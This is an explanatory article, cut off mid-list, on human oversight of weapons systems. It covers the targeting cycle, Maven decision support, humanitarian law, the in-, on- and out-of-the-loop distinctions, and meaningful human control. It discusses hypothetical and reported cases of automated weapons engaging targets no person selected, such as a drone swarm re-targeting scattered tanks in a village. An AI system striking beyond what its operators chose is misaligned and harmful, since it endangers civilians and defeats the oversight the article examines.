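# Human oversight of weapons systems: in the loop, on the loop, and the information needed to judge an attack or an escalation

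## How a target is chosen and struck, and what the law asks of the person who decides

Human oversight of weapons systems covers how people authorise, supervise and stop attacks in which machines help find the target, plan the strike or carry it out. Militaries describe this oversight by the person's position in a "loop" of detection, decision and attack. A person in the loop must approve each attack, and a person on the loop watches and can stop one. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene between activation and strike.

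Weapons that fire without a fresh human command have existed for more than a century. States agreed limits on automatic contact mines at sea in 1907, and in the 1980s the United States fielded two air-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis, that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators switched that mode on. More recently, militaries have started using software for the work that precedes a strike. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage by machine. Palantir builds the project's main product, the Maven Smart System. Every US combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations around the world) now uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than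 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

### From detection to strike

For targets that appear at short notice, US forces follow six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), lists what staff need at the start of each step and what they should have at the end. Targets planned in advance go through the same steps, mostly to confirm, change or cancel earlier decisions.

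Suppose a drone films a truck under netting beside a farmhouse, and the truck could be a rocket launcher. In the find step, an analyst or a program picks it out of the footage, and staff decide whether to pursue it, keep looking, drop it or enter it on the no-strike list, the register of things the force may not attack. In the fix step, they turn more sensors on the truck until they have positively identified it, located it precisely enough for a weapon and estimated how long it will stay within reach. They then track it. If the drone loses sight of the truck, they will probably have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.

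The decision comes in the fourth step, confusingly called "target". Staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may shoot. They choose a weapon, estimate the damage to the farmhouse and anyone in it, and put forward options. Someone with the necessary authority then approves one. This can be slow because there are so many requirements. In the engage step, the order goes to an aircrew or an artillery battery, and identification continues during the attack in case something changes. Assessment begins with a first look at the damage, and staff may then recommend a second strike.

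The commander authorises the use of a system and sets its limits, often well before a target appears. The operator approves or supervises individual attacks. One aircraft with both a camera and a missile may carry out every step from finding a target to striking it, with a much shorter route to approval.

Maven is now used in nearly every step. According to CSIS, computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video and put a yellow box around each possible target, and human analysts review the labels. The US command for the Middle East fed the system from 179 data sources in 2024. Once the user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it. The user compares time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) adds that the system can then process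 damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that, with Maven, 20 soldiers of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war in 2003. However, the 2022 figure comes from exercises, and the headcounts do not measure how often the targets were wrong.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." But before a person decides, software may already have determined which trucks the staff looked at, how each one is labeled and which weapon is listed first.

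### Autonomous weapons and decision support

Maven is a decision-support system, which is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action for a person to accept or reject. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition is more widely accepted than the public debate suggests. The Pentagon's wording, which appears in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), is almost identical to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict.

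The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a target. Its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and a match with a stored "target profile" triggers the strike. This doesn't require AI. Landmines work this way, and so do the rapid-fire guns that defend warships against missiles, at least in their automatic modes. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s, arguably does too. A missile that steers itself to a truck somebody has already picked is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, because a person selected the target.

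The user of a decision-support system sees a specific target, such as a truck in a particular place, before approving a strike, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon switches it on without knowing which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where.

The technical difference between decision support and an autonomous weapon can be small. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports, from conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026, that the company's platform can be set up so that an operator approves a target and the system completes the link from sensor to weapon. Only the operator's approval separates this setup from an autonomous weapon. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that decision support raises problems as urgent as those of autonomous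 weapons, because a person can have the formal power to refuse but lack the time or understanding to use it.

### What the software reports: a label and a score

The label on a possible target typically comes from a deep-learning classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. Engineers train it on many pictures that people have already labelled, say as launcher, truck or tractor. The program runs each picture through layers of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the result. After each batch of guesses, a training procedure measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this until the program also does well on pictures it was not trained on. Hua (2020) explains in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* that the program extracts the features that matter, such as launch tubes or a long flat bed, from the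 raw data without anyone specifying them by hand. For a new picture, the classifier computes a raw number z for each category and commonly converts these into scores that add up to 1, where the score for category i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all categories j. Raw numbers of 4, 2 and 1 for launcher, truck and tractor give scores of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the screen shows "launcher, 84%". The output includes no reason for the label or score and no information about who is in the farmhouse.

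### Three duties in an attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war fight. Three of its duties apply to the decision to strike the truck. In the ICRC's analysis, these duties bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out the attack, whatever machine they use.

Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians may not be attacked except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering may not be attacked either. An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A rocket launcher generally meets that test by its nature, but a farm truck that soldiers have borrowed to reach the front meets it only while they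 are using it. An identification that was correct yesterday may therefore no longer justify an attack today.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Expected harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as those from damage to a city's infrastructure. There is no formula for weighing the harm against the advantage, and the advantage can change with time. Destroying the same launcher may bring a large advantage on the eve of an offensive and very little a month later.

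Under the duty of precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose the weapon and method that will spare civilians most. Feasible means practically possible, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. Attackers must give warning where circumstances permit and, when two targets offer a similar advantage, pick the one that endangers civilians less. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm excessive. If a family comes out of the farmhouse while the missile can still be called off, the attacker must reassess the strike, even if it was approved ten minutes earlier.

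A decision to attack is judged on the information from all sources reasonably available to the decision-maker at the time, not in hindsight. It is less settled how much doubt the law allows. The 2023 text of the US Law of War Manual, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, allows commanders to attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith on the available information and take feasible precautions to verify the target. The older wording, reproduced by Lawfare, denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status. The ICRC holds that such a presumption exists for states that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty.

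Decision-makers may rely on "reasonably available" information, but the ICRC's position is that they must do everything feasible to obtain what they need and keep it current up to the launch. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* lists what a reasonable decision draws on: the quality and credibility of the sources, the remaining uncertainties and the possible alternative explanations. An operator whose screen shows only "launcher, 84%" has to get all of this from somewhere else.

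On February 28, 2026, a missile strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed over 170 people, most of them children. The site had once been part of a military base. According to Klare's account of a preliminary US military assessment, American intelligence maps failed to show that it had long been in civilian use. Officials thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and in May 2026 it was still unclear whether AI had played any part. Someone who approved the target from the map may have acted in good faith. The harder legal question is whether a feasible check, perhaps comparing the map with a recent photograph, would have exposed the mistake.

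A person using a decision-support tool makes these judgements at the usual moment, but partly from material that a machine has selected. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) says that the tool's outputs may inform a legally required decision but must not replace the human judgement in it. The ICRC does not oppose such tools and has told the United Nations that well-designed ones may help to reduce civilian harm. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) is more pessimistic and warns that states may come to accept probabilistic outputs in place of legal assessment. Both positions can be right, since the same tool may bring up a forgotten record of a school for one operator and hurry another past it.

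When activating an autonomous weapon, the user has to determine in advance that every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC concludes that nobody can do this without strict limits on the targets, the area and the duration.

### The attack and the wider conflict

The rules above apply to a single attack within a war. A separate body of law, *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may resort to force at all. Self-defence is the main justification, and Amoroso and colleagues list its requirements as immediacy, necessity and proportionality. Proportionality here concerns the scale of the state's whole response, not the civilian toll of one strike. An attack that destroys a launcher in an empty field can satisfy the three duties that govern a single attack and still belong to an unlawful war.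 A state may also hit back because it sincerely but wrongly believes it is under attack. The operator rarely has any say in these matters and works within an authority that others have granted. For the purposes of oversight, an attack is legitimate if it is lawful under the law of armed conflict and stays within that authority.

A conflict escalates when it widens or intensifies, for instance by spreading to new territory, drawing in new participants or involving more destructive weapons. A lawful attack can cause escalation, because much depends on how the adversary understands the attack and chooses to respond.

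The person who oversees a weapon must therefore be able to judge both whether an attack is legitimate and where it will lead, often from the same screen and in the same few minutes.

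## In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

Engineers spoke of humans "in the loop" long before anyone applied the term to weapons. In a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, M. J. Pedelty sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without one (DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). "On the loop" came later, when machines could carry out whole tasks while people watched.

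DiNapoli cites the definitions for weapons from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). With a human in the loop, a robot can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself, but an operator oversees and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both "without any human input or interaction".

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons differently. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to whatever the operator chose. Autonomous weapons, as defined above, include operator-supervised weapons, which are designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the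 damage becomes unacceptable.

Just Security roughly pairs "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. One problem is that the directive's term "autonomous" covers both weapons that a person supervises and weapons that nobody can stop, so a reader can't tell from the word alone whether anyone can intervene. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) pointed out this overlap in the directive's first version.

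The two schemes also depend on human decisions made at different moments. A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person selected the target, whereas a human is in the loop if the weapon needs that person's command to use force. The two decisions usually coincide, but the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to time its own shot. An operator could therefore select a target at noon, and the weapon could fire ten minutes later without a further order.

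Human Rights Watch and the US directive also treat supervision differently. Human Rights Watch calls any weapon "fully autonomous" if its human supervisor has so little influence that the weapon is effectively out of the loop, while the directive classifies a weapon by what its design permits. An air-defence gun with an exhausted, overloaded operator could be operator-supervised under the directive and fully autonomous under Human Rights Watch's definition. The directive does not cover mines, which nobody supervises once they are in the ground. Although the common definitions of an autonomous weapon are very similar, the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on one.

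### What happens if the person does nothing?

A simpler way to tell the three arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the operator leaves the desk. In the example of the truck beside the farmhouse, the missile does not launch if a human is in the loop. It launches if the human is on the loop or out of the loop, but with the human out of the loop, it would have launched even if the operator had stayed and objected.

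| Position | If the person does nothing | If the person objects | Nearest category in the US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | No attack | No attack | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | The attack goes ahead | The attack stops, if the order arrives in time | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead | Autonomous (no separate name for weapons without supervision) |

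In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) base a general account of AI systems on the difference between being in the loop and being on the loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but they can prevent, modify or override it. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch, which is outside the normal chain of causes but can change its course.

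Older scales of automation can hide the distinction. Baum and Laux discuss an influential scale from 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Level 6 is only one step further towards automation, but a human's failure to respond now allows the action instead of preventing it.

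Suppose an operator watches carefully, is satisfied with the planned strike and does nothing. A system that needs the operator's approval will not strike, but one that needs only the absence of a veto will, just as it would have with no operator present. Baum and Laux still think the watching matters, because an attentive operator would have stopped a bad strike. However, nobody can tell from a single strike whether the operator was paying attention.

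The difference matters when equipment fails. If the enemy jams the radio link, a weapon that needs approval for each attack does nothing, while one that attacks unless a person vetoes it keeps attacking without supervision. Requiring approval is usually safer for offensive strikes. But a warship that doesn't respond to an incoming missile may be lost, which is a good reason to let close-range defences fire by default.

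The line between on the loop and out of the loop is less sharp, because it depends on the veto window, which is the time between learning that a system is about to attack and the last moment at which someone can stop it. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in an area. The entry puts the gun out of the loop even though the commander who switched it on can also switch it off, and it treats the difference between on the loop and out of the loop as one of degree. This is compatible with Baum and Laux, who place the difference in kind between approval and veto. They also accept that a driver is not really on the loop for a car's automatic emergency braking, since it happens too fast for anyone to correct.

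"On the loop" is sometimes extended to people who cannot stop the decision at hand. They may review the system's records afterwards and adjust its future behaviour, or set limits in advance, as when a driver changes the distance at which the emergency brake responds. Both kinds of control are useful in war, where a commander may restrict a weapon to one valley for one hour. But these people are out of the loop for the individual attack, because a reviewer acts only after a mistaken strike has killed people, and the commander cannot call off an attack inside the valley once the weapon is out of contact.

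### Approval without oversight

According to Baum and Laux, a person who must approve every attack does not necessarily provide more oversight than one who can only stop it. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously, is in a position to do so, and can intervene to reduce the risks substantially. An operator who clicks "approve" on every target is in the loop but may meet none of these conditions. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Baum, conclude in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that a gate passed as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

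A well-prepared supervisor with a veto might therefore protect civilians better than an approver who never refuses. The argument is conceptual, and Baum and Laux apply it mainly to European law on civilian AI, so it isn't evidence of how often military approval becomes routine. But it does show that the number of approvals is a poor measure of oversight.

Baum and Laux go further and define oversight as something people do from on the loop. This definition fits a targeting cell awkwardly. An officer who studies the imagery, asks for another drone pass and refuses one strike in five is surely overseeing the system, even though no strike can happen without the officer's approval. Baum and Laux would answer that the officer has two roles. They worry that these roles conflict, because someone whose approval keeps the process moving becomes part of it and may lose the distance needed to judge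 it.

They suggest two remedies. An independent person at a higher level can look for patterns across many decisions, and the interface can show when the operator's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. In a targeting cell, the independent reviewer might notice that an operator had accepted 300 recommendations in a row. That would be a reason to check a sample of them, though not proof of carelessness, since the recommendations may all have been good.

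### Weapons that are hard to place

The US Navy first installed the Phalanx gun on a ship in 1980. The gun searches for incoming missiles, tracks them, fires at up to 4,500 rounds a minute and checks whether it has destroyed them. In automatic mode it fires if the crew do nothing, so the human is not in the loop. It fits the directive's operator-supervised category as long as the crew can stop it. Human Rights Watch prefers to call it "automatic", since it runs through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, and leaves the gun out of the ban it seeks on fully autonomous weapons. *Warfare* puts it out of the loop, because the crew's ability to monitor and react is so far below the machine's. The disagreement is about how predictable the gun is and how effective the crew's override is.

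Other defensive systems are harder to classify because accounts of the operator's job differ. *Warfare* groups Israel's Iron Dome with Phalanx. But Human Rights Watch's 2012 description would put a human in the loop, because Iron Dome sends a recommendation to an operator, who must decide almost at once whether to give the command to fire. Accounts also differ on the C-RAM, a land-based version of Phalanx that the United States sent to Iraq in 2005. A US Army publication had an operator certifying each target, which means the system needed the operator's approval to fire. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, thought the operator had only a veto.

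The Harpy's category under the directive depends partly on what the crew knew at launch. If they send the drone to search an area for any enemy radar, they have chosen a class of target and the drone's software selects the individual one, which makes the weapon autonomous. If they launch it at a radar they have already located, it could count as semi-autonomous. The directive puts some homing weapons that find their target after launch in that category, provided that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in view when the sensor switches on. The crew is on the loop during the search only if they can call the drone back.

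Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop can depend on operating procedure, as with Anduril's Altius drones. According to Just Security, the Altius 600 and 700 can recognise and track targets and coordinate their attacks as a swarm, and the company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone had identified a possible target, the operator had to choose whether to engage, so in the field the human was reportedly in the loop. The human's position was also open to question with the SGR-1, a sentry robot that South Korea tested along its border with the North in 2010. It needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode.

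An outside observer can't see such a setting by looking at the drone, and a commander under pressure may be able to change it. The directive partly accounts for this by having the Pentagon treat a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous when it decides which weapons need senior approval.

In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used small quadcopter drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone carried enough software to adjust its route after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets by camera, and detonate on impact. By the inaction test, a human was in the loop at the start, because there was no attack without a selection. But once a drone lost its signal, nobody could have called it off, even if a civilian had walked up to a targeted aircraft.

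The dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, also involves a missing radio link. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's possible use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, with no data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. The missing connection alone does not show whether the drone was autonomous. A drone may lose contact after an operator has picked out a particular convoy, as in Spiderweb, or an operator may launch it with only a description of what to hit. Only the second would be an autonomous weapon, so an investigator would need to know what the operator had chosen before contact ended.

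Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, looks like a clearer case. It is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area until it dives on a target. Just Security reports that it can operate where jamming blocks radio control, and can use AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. If this is right, the human is out of the loop. However, the "autonomous" label comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and the drone may not use these capabilities on every flight.

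### The tank formation that scatters

The directive explains "specific target group" mainly by example. A particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft qualifies, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not. Just Security tests the definition with a scenario in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. Before the swarm arrives, the tanks break formation and look for cover.

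Suppose an image shows eight tanks in a column on an empty road. An officer looks at it, selects the column and launches the swarm. At that point the officer is in the loop and the weapon is semi-autonomous. Twenty minutes later, tanks crossing open ground at 30 kilometres an hour could have travelled 10 kilometres, so the eight could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. The drones find six tanks, three of them in a village.

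If another drone had followed all eight tanks since the officer's decision, the swarm might still be able to attack only the ones the officer chose. Otherwise its software has little more than a description, such as "tank of this model in this area". Under the directive, that is a type of target, not a specific target group, and some of the six may belong to a different unit. The software is now selecting the targets, so the weapon has in effect changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous in mid-flight without anyone changing a setting.

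Another clause of the directive helps a little by requiring weapons to complete their engagements within a time, an area and other limits consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. If they can't, they must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. An officer who meant "that column, on that road" would probably expect the drones to get further input once the column scattered. But the definition doesn't settle whether a scattered group is still a group, and a swarm that stays within its time limit and search area may appear to comply.

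If jamming prevents the drones from asking, a strict rule would require them to abandon the attack. Commanders may resist this, because an enemy could then defeat a swarm simply by dispersing. The case for the rule is still strong, because the officer weighed the danger to civilians on an empty road and nobody has weighed it for the village. Just Security also says it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target could be held responsible if the swarm went on to violate the law of armed conflict. It calls for the Pentagon to clarify the definition in the update that a presidential memorandum ordered on June 5, 2026.

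### Whether to keep the loop

Several writers would rather drop the term "loop" altogether, most often because people who use it rarely say which decision they mean. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991. A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop for the choice of target but out of the loop for the interception.

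The problem gets worse as machines take on longer tasks. The US Air Force is developing unmanned "loyal wingman" aircraft, and its secretary at the time compared the pilot who directs them to someone calling plays in American football. DiNapoli writes that this pilot might seem to be on the loop, but notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, puts a human who only gives the initial order out of the loop. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card produced with Britain's defence science laboratory, adds people "over", "beside" and "after" the loop. Its definition of "in the loop" requires human input at every stage, which excludes an operator who approves only the final strike.

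People also disagree about where a weapon system begins. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. On that view, asking who is in the loop only for the missile would leave out the earlier step in which the software selects the target.

Another objection is that "in the loop" implies that the person is contributing, when they may not be. DiNapoli observes that the label applies equally to someone who is awake and someone who is asleep. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the confusion to two meanings of "loop". When a colleague keeps you in the loop, you receive information and normally don't have to act. In a control loop, sensors send in readings and instructions go back to the machinery. A commander who is merely told about every strike is in the loop only in the first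 sense. Wilson and colleagues accept that the metaphor suits remotely supervised robots but object to its use for decision software, so their criticism applies more to systems like Maven than to a drone with a pilot.

Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, doubts that a person on the loop will be able to pause, question and stop an active machine, and would put more effort into including people with varied expertise throughout its development. DiNapoli likewise objects that the loop draws attention to the last person in the chain and away from the designers. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but federal accident investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Having humans in the loop throughout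 made it easier to overlook the designers' role.

Heather Roff, who helped develop the idea of meaningful human control, makes a related argument in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. She argues that control over weapons consists of the rules and processes people set up, since nobody has ever had complete physical control of a weapon after releasing it. Requiring someone to press a button for each shot could favour an unguided mortar over a more accurate weapon that would do less harm.

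These objections are mostly right about how people use the phrase. According to Providence, US officials have often assured audiences that policy always requires a human in the loop, when it does so only for nuclear weapons. But people still need to know who must act for force to be used. DiNapoli acknowledges that supporters value the loop as a tool for regulation, and Wilson and colleagues themselves want designers to ask whether a machine acts unless it is stopped or only when it is told to.

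Baum and Laux propose naming the decision first. In their example, the same driver is in the loop for a car's lane changes, which the driver must confirm, and on the loop for its choice of route, which the driver can override. A rule for the drone swarm could likewise forbid any drone to strike a vehicle unless an operator has approved that particular vehicle in the past five minutes. Testers could check this by withholding approval and seeing whether any drone fires. The test would not show whether the operator exercises judgement, because the swarm would respond the same way to an operator who approved every vehicle without looking.

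## What makes human control meaningful

Under the standard of meaningful human control, a person must have enough information, time and authority to actually control an attack. An operator who approves every vehicle as a target without looking does not meet this standard. Supporters of the standard disagree about how much information is enough and who must have it.

### From a British campaign to the United Nations

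The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. In March 2013 a junior defence minister promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine, which described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as only a small technical step, and one that could be entirely legal. The two statements are compatible if "control" means very little. Somebody always sets at least a few limits on an autonomous weapon's mission, so a promise of human control that doesn't define "control" rules out almost nothing.

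Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, and listed three requirements. First, the operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. Second, an operator must start the attack with a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. On a strict reading, the second requirement rules out on-the-loop oversight, because the human takes no positive action against the particular target.

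By 2016 the term had reached the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing for the delegates, starts from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding why, doesn't exercise control in any real sense. The briefing calls for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action and accountability. It is less strict than the 2013 paper about the person's position. Someone has to start the weapon while the information is still relevant, but a later intervention may come from a person, a process or another system.

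Roff and Moyes were stricter about what counts as one attack. The law of armed conflict requires human judgement about each attack but doesn't define where an attack ends, and a single attack may involve several shots at several objects. If a commander could treat a week of strikes across a province as one attack, a single judgement at the start would cover them all. Roff and Moyes would not let a weapon move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it.

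Moyes explains in a companion paper, Article 36 (2016), that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer running time make an attack's outcome harder to predict, because people come and go and the commander's aims may change. But he accepts that a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

### How much information is enough?

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a person who sits in a room and, whenever a light bulb comes on, presses a button that fires a weapon. A human fires the weapon, but without any information about the target or the consequences.

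They compare this with a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot may have only seconds, and everything on the display comes from sensors and computers. But the pilot also knows how the missile behaves and what is happening in the wider battle, and uses this to judge whether the shot is lawful. Horowitz and Scharre think that the pilot has meaningful control, and they derive three components from such cases:

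1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained the operators, so that people can control it effectively.

No one person needs to know everything about an attack. A pilot who bombs a planned target may rely on the lawyers and staff who examined it beforehand, and each person is responsible for their own part. Horowitz and Scharre add that this reliance must not become blind trust.

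The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, had set a much higher standard in 2014. It wanted a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", time to deliberate, and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody could ever call back a stone from a sling. Sharkey, the committee's chair, nevertheless kept the word "full" in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), which lists five necessary conditions for a commander or operator: full awareness of the target area when starting a specific attack, the ability to notice and react to changes since the planning, active mental participation, enough time to deliberate, and a means to suspend or abort the attack rapidly.

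Horowitz and Scharre are right that "full" awareness is out of reach, but their own threshold has a different weakness, because people can feel well informed when they aren't. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle looks like a hostile fighter until a quick look around shows that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. When people think quickly and automatically, they make a coherent story out of the evidence at hand and don't search for what is missing, so an operator's confidence is poor evidence that the information was sufficient.

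### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey also classifies weapons by how the choice of target reaches the person. He adapts the levels from research on how people supervise machines.

| Level | Arrangement | Position of the human | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | In the loop | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | In the loop | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
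| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | In the loop | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and attacks unless a person vetoes it in a short time | On the loop | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks without a person | Out of the loop | Unacceptable |

The phrase "in the loop" covers the first three levels, but Sharkey rejects level 3, in which the program suggests one target for a person to approve. He does so because people who receive a single suggestion tend to accept it and stop looking for evidence against it. He also worries about level 2 if the program ranks its list of targets, since a hurried operator may take the one at the top.

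An operator's level does not always show whether the five conditions are met. An operator at level 3 who has half an hour, a live video feed and an analyst to question could come close to meeting all five. An operator at level 1 might deliberate all morning using an outdated map. The levels are probably best understood as a forecast of whether a person will deliberate, and the forecast can be wrong in a particular case.

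### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper treats a weapon, its software and the people around it as one such process, and sets two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

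Under the tracking condition, the system must respond both to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it. They borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P stand for "children are present at the target". A method for finding out whether P is true must satisfy two conditionals:

- If P were false, the method would not report P.
- If P were true, the method would report P.

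Being right on one occasion is not enough. A sensor that always reports "no children" is correct at every empty site, but it fails the second conditional. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss an image classifier that told wolves from huskies because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A launcher classifier could make the same mistake with camouflage netting if most of the launchers in its training pictures had been under nets.

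Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test requires a system to meet a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, and to change its behaviour when people's reasons change. If a commander learns that a family has moved into the farmhouse and no longer wants the strike, a weapon that still attacks fails the test, even if its sensors are excellent.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose the programmers know the software's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the software because they have had too little training. Nobody meets both requirements, so the system is outside meaningful human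 control.

On this account, the person who understands the system doesn't have to operate it or decide shortly before the strike, so a weapon with the human out of the loop could in principle be under meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the robots of 2018 could not meet the account's conditions in unstructured surroundings. They also accept that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, so such control makes someone answerable for an attack without making the attack legitimate.

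In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) notes that the framework deliberately leaves open what it means to "understand" a system, which could be knowing how it usually behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic. The first might take a few weeks of training, while the second is beyond most operators. Kozlovski mainly objects that the relevant reasons do not always favour one action. Proportionality seems an obvious case, since two careful officers might disagree about whether a strike on the same farmhouse would be proportionate. If the program then recommends a strike, its recommendation settles a question that the reasons left open, and the operator may not notice that there was a choice.

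### Five questions before a strike

These accounts ask the person to know different things. Article 36 wants to know why this object came up as a target. Horowitz and Scharre ask for whatever a judgement of lawfulness requires. Sharkey stresses the state of the target area now, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven the limits of the machine. Combined with the legal duty to take precautions, they suggest a checklist of five questions:

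1. What is the target, why did the system pick it, and what would destroying it achieve?
2. Who is near it?
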